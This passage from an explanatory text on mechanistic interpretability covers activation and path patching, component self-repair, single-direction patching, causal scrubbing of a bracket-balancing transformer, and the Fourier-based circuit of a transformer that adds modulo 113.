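With the second cache, the researcher can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer, whereas restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

Suppose two heads output $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component combines them. The table shows the combined output when the researcher patches one head.

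| Combination | Corrupt one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$: either head suffices | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| $\min(a,b)$: both heads are necessary | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 |
| $(a+b)/2$: the heads add up | falls from 1 to 0.5 | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

A researcher would miss both heads in the first row by only corrupting, and both heads in the second row by only restoring. Doing both reveals the heads in every case and gives a clue about how they combine.

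Restoring can also give a late component credit for what earlier components computed. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the prediction. Only restoring the neuron brings it back, because the neuron's cached value already contains the result of the earlier steps. In the extreme case, restoring the final residual stream at the answer position always gives a score of 1, so that score can't be used to tell how the model reached the answer.

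Components in real models seem to work jointly. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. These figures use probability, which exaggerates changes near the middle of its range, but the joint effect was typically at least 20 per cent larger than the sum across the measures they tried. The MLPs may depend on one another's outputs, as with the minimum, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them.

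### Direct and indirect effects

An ordinary patch changes everything that depends on the patched activation. Suppose head A writes 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later head B reads A's output and writes twice that value. The logit difference is the sum of the two outputs, so patching A's corrupted output into the clean run lowers it from 3 to 0. The result would be the same if A's output had no direct effect on the logits and B wrote three times A's output.

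Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing A's output for only some of the components that read it. Changing only what reaches the logits directly lowers the difference to 2, and changing only what reaches B lowers it to 1. Wang and colleagues use four forward passes, with one head as the sender and some later inputs as the receivers:

1. The first pass runs the corrupted input and caches all activations.
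2. The second does the same for the clean input.
3. The third runs the clean input with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. The researcher records what the receivers would now get.
4. The fourth runs the clean input again with only the recorded values inserted at the receivers. Everything after them responds normally, and the researcher reads the logit difference.

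The receivers can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final residual stream. The third pass recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" effect here includes routes through MLPs and excludes only routes through other heads, whereas direct logit attribution excludes both kinds of route.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They first used the final stream as the receiver. Corrupting any of three heads greatly reduced the logit difference, and corrupting either of two others greatly increased it. They then used the queries of the three helpful heads as receivers and found four earlier heads with large effects. Repeating this process led to a circuit of 26 heads.

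Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test the standard account of induction heads, described above, in a two-layer attention-only model: queries and values use only the token at their own position, and keys use only the output of a previous-token head. They fed unrelated text through all the other paths into two induction heads and measured the average absolute change in the loss per token, $D_{\text{account}}$. They compared it with the change when unrelated text went through every path into these heads, $D_{\text{all}}$:

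$$\text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{account}}}{D_{\text{all}}}$$

The standard account explained 28 per cent. Letting first-layer heads pass on the same tokens raised this to 49 per cent, and including the last few tokens before the match raised it to 55 per cent. One of the heads also favoured tokens that tend to be repeated, whatever came before them. Including this preference raised the figure to 73.5 per cent. The measure is strict because an error on one token can't cancel an error on another. Even so, the simple mechanism accounts for much less of what these heads do than their attention patterns suggest.

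Path patching doesn't test what information each path carries. Causal scrubbing, a more general method, can test that as well.

### A transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) applied patching to a small model with a mathematical task. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. Each curve has a sequence of integers $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$, called Frobenius traces. For most primes $p$, $a_p$ is $p+1$ minus the number of points on the curve modulo $p$.

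The model has two layers of width 128, with four heads and 512 neurons in each. Its input is an extra token, from which it reads its answer, followed by the first 128 traces, rescaled. Across 50 training runs, it correctly classified 98.7 per cent of rank-0 curves and 99.5 per cent of rank-1 curves. Konda took 200 pairs of curves, each with a clean rank-0 input and a corrupted rank-1 input, and restored the residual stream at one layer and position at a time. The table compares some of the recovery scores for layer 0 with the attention one head in that layer gave to each position.

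| Position | Recovery score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 11 has the highest attention weight in the table but one of the smaller effects, while position 31 has the largest effect and almost no attention. Konda concludes that attention shows that prime positions matter but not which ones matter most.

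All the effects are small, and the ten largest add up to only 0.20, so the model probably combines evidence from many positions. Three of the five neurons that best separate the ranks also support this. They weight the traces almost exactly as the Mestre-Nagao sum does, which is a known formula that estimates the rank by adding up $a_p\log p/p$ over many primes.

A weakness of the pairs is that patching one position can create a sequence that belongs to no curve. If $m$ and $n$ share no factor, then $a_{mn}=a_m a_n$, so $a_{26}=a_2 a_{13}$. Replacing only the value at position 13 generally breaks this rule. Positions 9, 25 and 26 are among the ten with the largest effects, so the model does respond to composite positions and may also respond to the broken rule.

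Restoring the stream at layer 1 had an effect only at the answer token. If Konda restored it after that layer, this result was inevitable, because the classifier reads only that token. If he restored it before the layer, the result would show that layer 0 had already moved all the evidence to the answer token.

Konda also used direct logit attribution on the 50 models. The layer-1 MLP made the largest contribution, on average 7.5 times that of a single head. All the heads together accounted for less than 15 per cent of the variance in the logits across curves, but this counts only what the heads add directly. The MLP also depends on the heads for the information it classifies, because the answer token starts out the same for every curve and information about the traces can reach it only through attention.

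A linear probe on 20 neurons in that MLP scored a random rank-0 curve above a random rank-1 curve 99.2 per cent of the time, so the rank can be decoded from these neurons. To test whether the model needs only these 20, a researcher would have to ablate the other 492. The model may also rely on other neurons, since none of the ten whose weights connect them most strongly to the answer is among the 20.

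### When other components compensate

Removing an important component can have little effect because other components compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the answer's name, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Heads that had contributed little before now wrote the answer. Of the two heads that normally reduce the logit difference, one reduced it less and the other increased it.

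Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backups. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. Heimersheim and Nanda estimated that compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a component that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

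Compensation also occurs outside hand-made tasks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, averaging for each head over the 2 per cent of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. When many of the heads in later layers were removed, other components partly compensated, but performance still fell by a small, noticeable amount.

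Part of this is better described as a brake coming off than as a spare part taking over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the removal of the copying heads, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The head's share of the compensation is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

The two heads that lower the answer's score accounted for 39 per cent. At least one of them lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the copying heads are removed.

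The list of compensating components is probably incomplete. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that researchers have found these components by removing something and measuring what changed, and that the measure they used is less reliable further from the output. This would explain why all the known examples are in late layers.

Training may be able to reduce the problem. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two six-layer models with the same unusual architecture, the first to predict the next token from every layer and the second only from the last layer. Removing two chosen heads lowered the probability of correct capitalisation by 11.4 percentage points in the first model and 2.1 in the second. For pronouns with a clear gender, the drops were 2.0 and 0.3 points.

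These tests had only 8 and 16 cases. A third test, on pronouns that require general knowledge, had 50 cases and produced the largest ratio, with average changes of 1.15 and 0.05 points. But the standard deviation in the first model was 6.32 points, which gives a standard error of about 0.9, so the true average could easily be zero. The removed heads were in the last layer, where no later head could respond. The larger effects therefore probably reflect how training divided the work among components, rather than a weaker response to the removal.

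### Patching a single direction

Replacing a whole activation shows that it contains something the model uses, but not which part. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction $v$, a vector of length 1, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$a_{\text{patched}}=a_{\text{corrupted}}+\big((a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that this can produce the right answer through a route that is normally inactive. In its example, three neurons $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ have the values $x$, 0 and $x$ for an input $x$, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. The model normally uses only the third neuron, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0. Suppose the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 1.

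| Patch in the corrupted run | Neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First two neurons, in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in those neurons | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching both neurons in full does not change the model's answer, but patching one direction within them produces the clean answer. The first neuron's activation differs between the inputs, and the patch adds half of this difference to the second neuron, which is strongly connected to the output.

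One check is to remove the part of the direction that later components can't read and patch what remains. Here, only the second neuron's direction remains, and its value is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Another check is to compare how much the activations vary along the removed part and the remaining part. If nearly all the variation is along the removed part, the route is probably dormant.

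*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports the earlier study's corresponding figures for the names task. Patching one direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole MLP raised it by 8 per cent. Checking that the patched activation has a normal size wouldn't expose the problem, because the change along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two runs.

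Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the network's weights allow or to control its output, since the dormant route does lead to the answer. But that doesn't show that the model uses this route when nobody intervenes. A gap between the two patches can also arise without a dormant route, because different parts of an activation can have opposing effects that cancel when a researcher replaces them all. In the earlier study, even the direction that passed the checks had a larger effect than the whole activation it came from.

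## Which components check brackets in a three-layer transformer?

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked out how a small transformer checks whether brackets balance and tested their explanation with a strict form of patching. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. Its input is a start marker at position 0, followed by up to 40 brackets, an end marker and padding. Attention is bidirectional, so each position can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones. This allows the model to give its answer at position 0.

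The training data contained 100,000 strings, including some that other models had misclassified. The researchers explained only how the model handles randomly generated strings, because it does poorly on the trickier ones. About 26 per cent of the random strings were balanced. On these random strings, the model was right 99.99 per cent of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. The loss is the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

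### The equal-count test and the horizon test

Let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets in the suffix that starts at position $i$ and runs to the end of the string. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- The equal-count test requires $p_1=\tfrac12$, so the whole string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- The horizon test requires $p_i\le\tfrac12$ at every position, so no suffix has more opening than closing brackets.

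The horizon test ensures that every opening bracket has a closing bracket to its right to pair with, and the equal-count test ensures that no closing bracket is left over. The string `())(` passes the first test and fails the second:

| Start of suffix | Suffix | Share of opening brackets | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `(` | 1 | fails |
| 3 | `)(` | 1/2 | passes |
| 2 | `))(` | 1/3 | passes |
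| 1 | `())(` | 1/2 | passes |

The original write-up gives the condition above but then contradicts it by stating that a string fails if the share is ever below half. The second statement can't be right, because every balanced string ends in a closing bracket, where the share is 0.

A string with more opening than closing brackets fails both tests, because the whole string is also a suffix. A string such as `()))` fails only the equal-count test.

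### From the answer back to the first layer

The researchers started with the heads that write directly to position 0, where the model gives its answer. They used a variant of direct logit attribution that doesn't freeze the normalisation. It keeps one head's output $r$, adds the rest of the final residual stream $y'$ from a random other string, and averages the model's output $f$ over many such strings:

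$$\text{attribution}=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[f(r+y')\big]$$

Freezing the normalisation gave similar results. Three heads seemed to matter: 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero). The first guess was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test and head 2.1 that of the horizon test.

A plot of the attributions of heads 2.0 and 2.1 supported part of this. Both heads favoured "balanced" on balanced strings. On strings that failed only the equal-count test, head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" and head 2.1 favoured "balanced", as expected. But on about half of the strings that failed only the horizon test, head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" when it should have favoured "balanced". Head 2.1 also favoured "balanced" on some strings that failed both tests.

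The strings that head 2.0 unexpectedly rejected began with a closing bracket. A little counting shows why they made up about half of the group. Of all strings with $m$ brackets of each kind, half begin with a closing bracket, and a fraction $1/(m+1)$ are balanced. Among the unbalanced ones, the share that begins with a closing bracket is therefore

$$\frac{1/2}{m/(m+1)}=\frac{m+1}{2m}$$

This is 52.5 per cent for strings of 40 brackets. So head 2.0 seems to carry the result of a combined test of whether the first bracket is an opening one and the counts are equal. The model checks the first bracket even though this is logically unnecessary. A string with equal counts that starts with a closing bracket always fails the horizon test at position 2.

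According to the researchers, heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy this result from position 1 to position 0. Position 1 is a convenient place to compute it because the first bracket is there, so the suffix starting at that position is the whole string. Head 2.1 gathers the horizon test results from all positions and attends mostly to the positions where the test fails.

The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn the shares $p_i$ into yes-or-no results. The equal-count test needs a non-linear step, since no weighted sum can separate a share of 0.5 from both 0.4 and 0.6. Two neurons could do it as in the parity example above, with $2p-1$ in place of the sum of the two bits. Their total would be $|2p-1|$, which is zero only when $p$ is 0.5. The horizon test at a single position needs only one such neuron, because it only has to detect whether $2p-1$ is positive. The researchers didn't work out which neurons the model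 uses.

### How head 0.0 measures the share of opening brackets

The shares come from head 0.0. When the query position holds an opening bracket, the head's attention scores hardly depend on whether the other positions hold opening or closing brackets. To a first approximation, it attends equally to its own position and every later one, and ignores earlier ones.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proved that attention patterns alone are too flexible to reveal the algorithm even in a restricted class of two-layer transformers for bracket languages, so the explanation also has to cover what the head writes. Let $h_{\text{open}}$ be the vector that it would write if it attended only to opening brackets, and $h_{\text{close}}$ the vector for closing brackets. These vectors barely change direction from one position to another. With equal attention to every bracket in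 the suffix, the output is

$$p_i\,h_{\text{open}}+(1-p_i)\,h_{\text{close}}=\frac{h_{\text{open}}+h_{\text{close}}}{2}+(2p_i-1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}}-h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every string. It is also small if the two vectors are nearly opposite and of similar length. Their cosine similarity is −0.995, so they point in almost exactly opposite directions. Dropping the constant leaves the researchers' formula for the head's output:

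$$\phi(p_i)=(2p_i-1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}}-h_{\text{close}}}{2}$$

The output therefore always lies on a single line. It is zero when the suffix has equal numbers of each bracket, and its sign depends on which bracket is more common. In `())(`, the formula gives zero at position 1, where the counts are equal, and the largest possible positive value at position 4, where the horizon test fails.

The formula covers only positions that hold an opening bracket, but these are enough for both tests. The combined count test requires an opening bracket at position 1. For the horizon test, if we lengthen the suffix one bracket at a time from the right, opening brackets can only become the majority when we add another one, so the first failure is always at an opening bracket.

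The real attention pattern is less tidy. Head 0.0 gives some attention to the brackets before its own position, so the researchers defined an adjusted share,

$$p_i^{\text{adj}}=b_i\,p_{\text{prefix}}+(1-b_i)\,p_{\text{suffix}}$$

where $b_i$ is the attention that goes to the earlier brackets. If the counts are equal overall and opening brackets are in the majority in the suffix, they must be in the minority in the prefix. Each bracket in the suffix gets more attention than each bracket in the prefix, so the adjusted share is still above a half. On strings with equal counts, the adjusted test thus gives the same result as the original one at every position.

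On other strings, the share and the adjusted share can differ, which explains some of the odd points in the plot. For example, in a string of seven closing brackets followed by an opening one, the last suffix is a single opening bracket, so its share is 1. But if 60 per cent of the head's attention goes to the seven closing brackets, the adjusted share is 0.4, and head 2.1 may fail to detect the failure. The model still gets the right answer because head 2.0 detects that the counts are unequal.

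### Causal scrubbing

The explanation so far is in words, supported by plots and weights. To test it, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced a method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that lists which activations should be interchangeable if an explanation is correct. If a head carries only the result of the equal-count test, swapping its output for its output on any other string with the same result should make no difference. Any activation that is unimportant under the explanation can come from a random string. The method makes all the permitted swaps at once and measures how much worse the model performs.

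For the first guess about the three heads, one trial goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference string, such as `())(`, whose correct answer is "unbalanced".
2. Take the output of head 1.0 from another string that passes the equal-count test, such as `(())`, and the output of head 2.0 from a third, such as `)(`.
3. Take the output of head 2.1 from a string that fails the horizon test, such as `((()`.
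4. Take everything else in the final residual stream from one random string.
5. Add these parts together, let the model finish its calculation, and compute the loss against the correct answer for the reference string.

The model never processes the reference string. A more detailed explanation also specifies what input each head uses. For this kind of explanation, the researcher repeats the procedure backwards through the model, choosing for each earlier component a new string that gives the same result on the relevant test as the later component's string. The method copies components that feed several others so that every path through the model can have its own input.

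The score is the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the model's answers are randomly reassigned to other strings. A perfect explanation scores 100 per cent, and one no better than shuffling scores 0.

### What each experiment changed

Chan and colleagues used 2,000 trials for each version of the explanation.

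| Experiment | Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 0b | Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0: equal-count test; head 2.1: horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, with the combined count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | As 1b, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 relying on head 0.0 at position 1 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
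| 2b | As 2a, with only $\phi(p)$ in head 0.0's output mattering | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, with a separate string for head 2.1's input at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with the adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Adding the check on the first bracket raised the score from 88 to 93 per cent. Without this check, a balanced string could receive head outputs from a string such as `)(()`, on which the heads favour "unbalanced". The loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced strings.

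But the researchers already knew about the first bracket from their plots. If they had seen only the 88 per cent result from experiment 1a, they would have had no reason to suspect that they had missed anything. The method does little to expose a wrong variable that is strongly correlated with the right one.

Experiment 2a tested a more specific claim about heads 1.0 and 2.0. It let them keep only whether the first bracket was an opening one and head 0.0's output at position 1, taken from a string with the same result on the combined test. The score fell back to 88 per cent. One possible reason is that head 1.1 detects some horizon failures and copies this information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. The experiment treated this path as unimportant.

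In experiment 2b, the researchers split the output of head 0.0 into $\phi(p)$ and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with one from a random string. The score didn't change, which supports the claim that the useful information lies along one line. This result doesn't show that they had the right value of $p$ for every string, because errors in $p$ would already have lowered the score in 2a.

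Experiment 3a was the harshest. For each position that head 2.1 reads, it used a separate string that agreed with the others only on the horizon test at that position, so it could combine activations from 40 different strings. The head responds to a failure at any position, so a single misleading activation can change the answer. If each activation had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly signalling a failure, 40 of them would produce at least one false alarm 55 per cent of the time. The loss on balanced strings was 3.61, which means the model was often confidently wrong about them.

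The adjusted share raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent by removing some of these false alarms. For example, in `((((()`, the suffix at position 5 is `()`, which passes the plain horizon test. But head 0.0 also attends to the four opening brackets before it, so the residual stream at that position can still contain a sign of imbalance. The adjusted test therefore counts the position as a failure.

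The last experiment combined the explanations of both routes and scored 72 per cent. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses in 2b and 3b, so the errors in the two explanations added together.

### When a more specific explanation scores better

Two more specific versions of experiment 3a scored higher than 3a itself, although a more specific explanation allows more swaps and so should usually score worse. Experiment 3a took the whole residual stream at each position from one string and scored 77 per cent. The first new version took the combined output of the layer-0 attention and the first two MLPs from one string, and the rest of the stream from a random one, and scored 81 per cent. The second took the attention output and the two MLP outputs from three different strings and scored 84 per cent.

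The explanation hadn't improved. Strings that pass the horizon test at a position can still carry other signs of imbalance there, spread over several parts of the stream. Taking the parts from different strings makes these signs less likely to appear in several parts at once. Suppose 10 per cent of strings have such a sign, it adds 1 to each of four parts, and head 2.1 responds if the total is above 2. When all four parts come from one string, the head responds 10 per cent of the time. When they come from four different strings, at least three of the strings must have the sign, which happens in 0.4 per cent of trials.

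Chan and colleagues reject the higher scores because an explanation that allows the parts to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same string, and that experiment scores 77 per cent. In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, they propose letting an opponent add restrictions to an explanation, such as keeping certain parts together. If a restriction changes the score considerably, the original explanation left out something important. They hadn't found a way to do this when the opponent needs to divide the model differently.

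*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* later tested the method on small computations with known steps. One added four digits in a fixed order, and explanations that had the order more wrong got worse scores. But the claim that another computation checked whether $x_0>x_1$ got a perfect score, although the computation compared $1/x_0$ with $1/x_1$. The two comparisons always give the same answer for positive numbers, and the explanation didn't specify the steps in between. For the same reason, even a high score in experiment 1b can't show how the bracket model computes its tests.

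False explanations could also pass when the swaps improved the answers on some inputs and worsened them on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. One suggestion in the discussion that followed was to judge an explanation by the most damaging set of swaps it allows.

### Is 72 per cent a good score?

The percentages look better than they are because the baseline is so poor. Shuffling gives a loss of 4.30 because the model is almost always very confident, and a confident answer that lands on the wrong string is extremely costly. A model that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would do much better:

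$$-(0.26\ln0.26+0.74\ln0.74)\approx0.57$$

By the formula above, this constant guess recovers 87 per cent of the loss without using any information about the string. The final explanation's loss of 1.22 is more than twice that of the constant guess. Experiments 1a, 2a and 2b barely beat the constant guess, and 3a and 3b don't beat it. Only 1b is clearly better, with about half the loss.

After publication, the researchers agreed that they should probably have included this comparison. They still consider the result meaningful, because the model remains just as confident after the swaps, so each error adds a lot to the loss. They expect that rescaling the model's outputs to a more suitable level of confidence would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess.

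The accuracy figures partly support this reply. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time, and the scrubbed model was right 82 per cent of the time. If the scrubbed model gave every answer with 82 per cent confidence, its loss would be 0.47, below 0.57. So the complete explanation captures some of what the model does, but the improvement over guessing is modest. If the baseline is 74 per cent accuracy instead of shuffled answers, the complete explanation covers about a third of the distance to a perfect score, while 1b covers about two thirds.

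A control for head 0.0 leads to a similar conclusion. In experiment 2a, heads 1.0 and 2.0 depended on its output at position 1, and the score was 88 per cent. When the researchers took that output from a random string instead, the score was 84 per cent. The difference is larger than the sampling error, so the head does matter on this route, but only 4 of the 88 points are evidence for it. Head 2.1 had the correct result of the horizon test in both versions, which probably explains much of the rest.

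*Causal scrubbing* warns that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing explanations. As comparisons, the experiments support the check on the first bracket and the adjusted share, since each lowered the loss without dividing the model's activations more finely.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the study of models with mostly zero weights from the first section, reports that its circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Even a weaker test, which replaces only the unimportant activations with those from other inputs, was much harder to pass than mean ablation, so the study used mean ablation.

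### Do other bracket models work the same way?

Redwood's results come from one trained model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small bracket classifiers with one to three layers. These models could attend only to earlier positions and gave the answer at the end. Every training string either passed both the equal-count test and the nesting test or failed both, so a model could learn either rule. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of this kind.

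Li and colleagues then tried strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting, such as `))((())(`. Some models rejected nearly all of them, while others accepted them because the counts were equal. A few judged these strings by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they didn't use on ordinary strings. These few models all had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training. The unnecessary check on the first bracket in Redwood's model might have a similar origin, but that is a guess.

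One-layer models never learned nesting. In deeper models that did, Li and colleagues often found heads that attended differently to violations, the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, than to other positions. Some of these heads always attended to the violations, much as head 2.1 does in Redwood's model. Others attended to either the violations or the other positions, depending on whether the last position was itself a violation.

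Both kinds of head were associated with correct nesting, but their effects were opposite. Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all available positions. This made models with the first kind of head worse at rejecting badly nested strings and models with the second kind better at it. The second kind's attention pattern had therefore interfered with the rule it predicted.

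On ordinary strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects there correlated weakly (0.24) with its effects on badly nested strings. This is a problem for Redwood's evidence too, because its data contained few strings that pass the combined count test but fail the horizon test. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles strings for which the two tests give different results.

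The training data also influences which rule a model learns. In the same task, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) estimated how each training string would affect the complexity of the two solutions. It measured complexity by how tightly the loss constrains the weights around each solution. The strings whose effects on the two solutions differed most were nearly nested or had nearly equal counts of opening and closing brackets. Changing how often these strings appeared in training changed the proportion of models that learned each rule.

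## How does a one-layer transformer add modulo 113?

To add two numbers modulo 113, we add them and keep the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. Its input has three tokens: the numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 112, and an equals sign. The model gives its answer at the equals sign. It has one layer of width 128, with four attention heads of width 32 and 512 ReLU neurons.

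The model has no normalisation, so direct logit attribution avoids the errors caused by freezing the normalisation scale. The part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP adds little to the answer. The logits are therefore roughly the neuron activations multiplied by one fixed matrix $W_L$, which combines the MLP's output weights with the unembedding and has 113 rows and 512 columns.

Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, where its final loss was about $2.4\times10^{-7}$.

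### Neurons as tables, and tables as waves

If we cache the model's activations for every pair, we get 12,769 values for each neuron at the equals sign. We can arrange these values by $a$ and $b$, as in the subtraction study, to form a 113-by-113 table of everything the neuron does on this task. Together, the 512 tables hold about 6.5 million numbers, or 26 megabytes.

A reader can learn almost nothing from a single entry, and even a whole row can look like noise. For example, a row might begin 1.00, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00. These values follow a regular wave that completes 42 cycles between 0 and 113. They look irregular because the wave advances by more than a third of a cycle from one entry to the next.

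The discrete Fourier transform finds such waves. It rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 pairs of waves:

$$f(a)=c_0+\sum_{k=1}^{56}\big(A_k\cos(w_ka)+B_k\sin(w_ka)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of cycles. To find $A_k$, we multiply each list entry by the matching value of the cosine, add the products and multiply the total by 2/113. The list has 113 numbers and the transform returns 113 coefficients, so no information is lost. In the row above, one coefficient is 1 and the other 112 are 0. For a table, the transform runs along both axes and returns 12,769 coefficients for products of waves, such as $\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)$.

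Random numbers would give coefficients of broadly similar size at every frequency, so a table with a few large coefficients has structure to explain. A table without them may still have structure, because the waves that reveal it depend on the task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) notes that an earlier study of modular multiplication found all frequencies in use. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the paper uses waves in the exponent instead.

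### From the embeddings to the logits

**Embeddings.** The learned vectors for the 113 numbers have significant Fourier components at only 6 of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the model make significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called the key frequencies. The sixth can be decoded from the embeddings, but the model hardly seems to use it.

**Attention.** At the equals sign, the heads pay almost no attention to the equals sign itself, so each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. The query is always the same, so the score for a number depends only on that number. In each head, these scores follow a single wave, which explains between 92 and 99 per cent of their variance. The weight on $a$ is close to $\tfrac12+\delta$, where

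$$\delta=\alpha\big(\cos(wa)-\cos(wb)\big)+\beta\big(\sin(wa)-\sin(wb)\big)$$

The frequency is 35 in head 0, 52 in head 2 and 42 in heads 1 and 3. If $g(a)$ is the vector that a head writes when it attends only to $a$, its actual output is

$$\big(\tfrac12+\delta\big)g(a)+\big(\tfrac12-\delta\big)g(b)=\frac{g(a)+g(b)}{2}+\delta\,\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)$$

In heads 0 and 2, $g$ consists almost entirely of waves at the head's own frequency. The last term therefore contains products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, which the model needs for addition. Heads 1 and 3 write nearly the same $g$, with all five frequencies, but have opposite values of $\delta$, so their last terms cancel. Together they add $g(a)+g(b)$ to the stream, which makes the embeddings' waves larger.

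A head computes products in this way only for frequencies 35 and 52. For the other three, the neurons presumably do most of the multiplying.

**Neurons.** For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activations. These neurons write to the logits at the same frequency. For example, the weights from the 44 neurons with frequency 14 to the 113 logits contain only a sine and a cosine of frequency 14.

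**Logits.** Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, approximate $W_L$ with a remainder smaller than 0.55 per cent of its size. Only 20 of the 12,769 possible components in the logits are significant. A sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, explains 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

### Addition as rotation

Waves can be used to add because each number $a$ can be placed on a circle at the angle $w_ka$, where adding two numbers means adding their angles. Subtracting 113 turns the angle back by $k$ full circles, so a sum and its remainder modulo 113 land on the same point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line.

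The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each angle. The angle-addition identities then give the sine and cosine of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This step multiplies activations that depend on $a$ by activations that depend on $b$, so it needs the heads and the neurons. The last step compares the sum with each possible answer $c$:

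$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

$\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each possible answer $c$, so the model can store them in $W_L$. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

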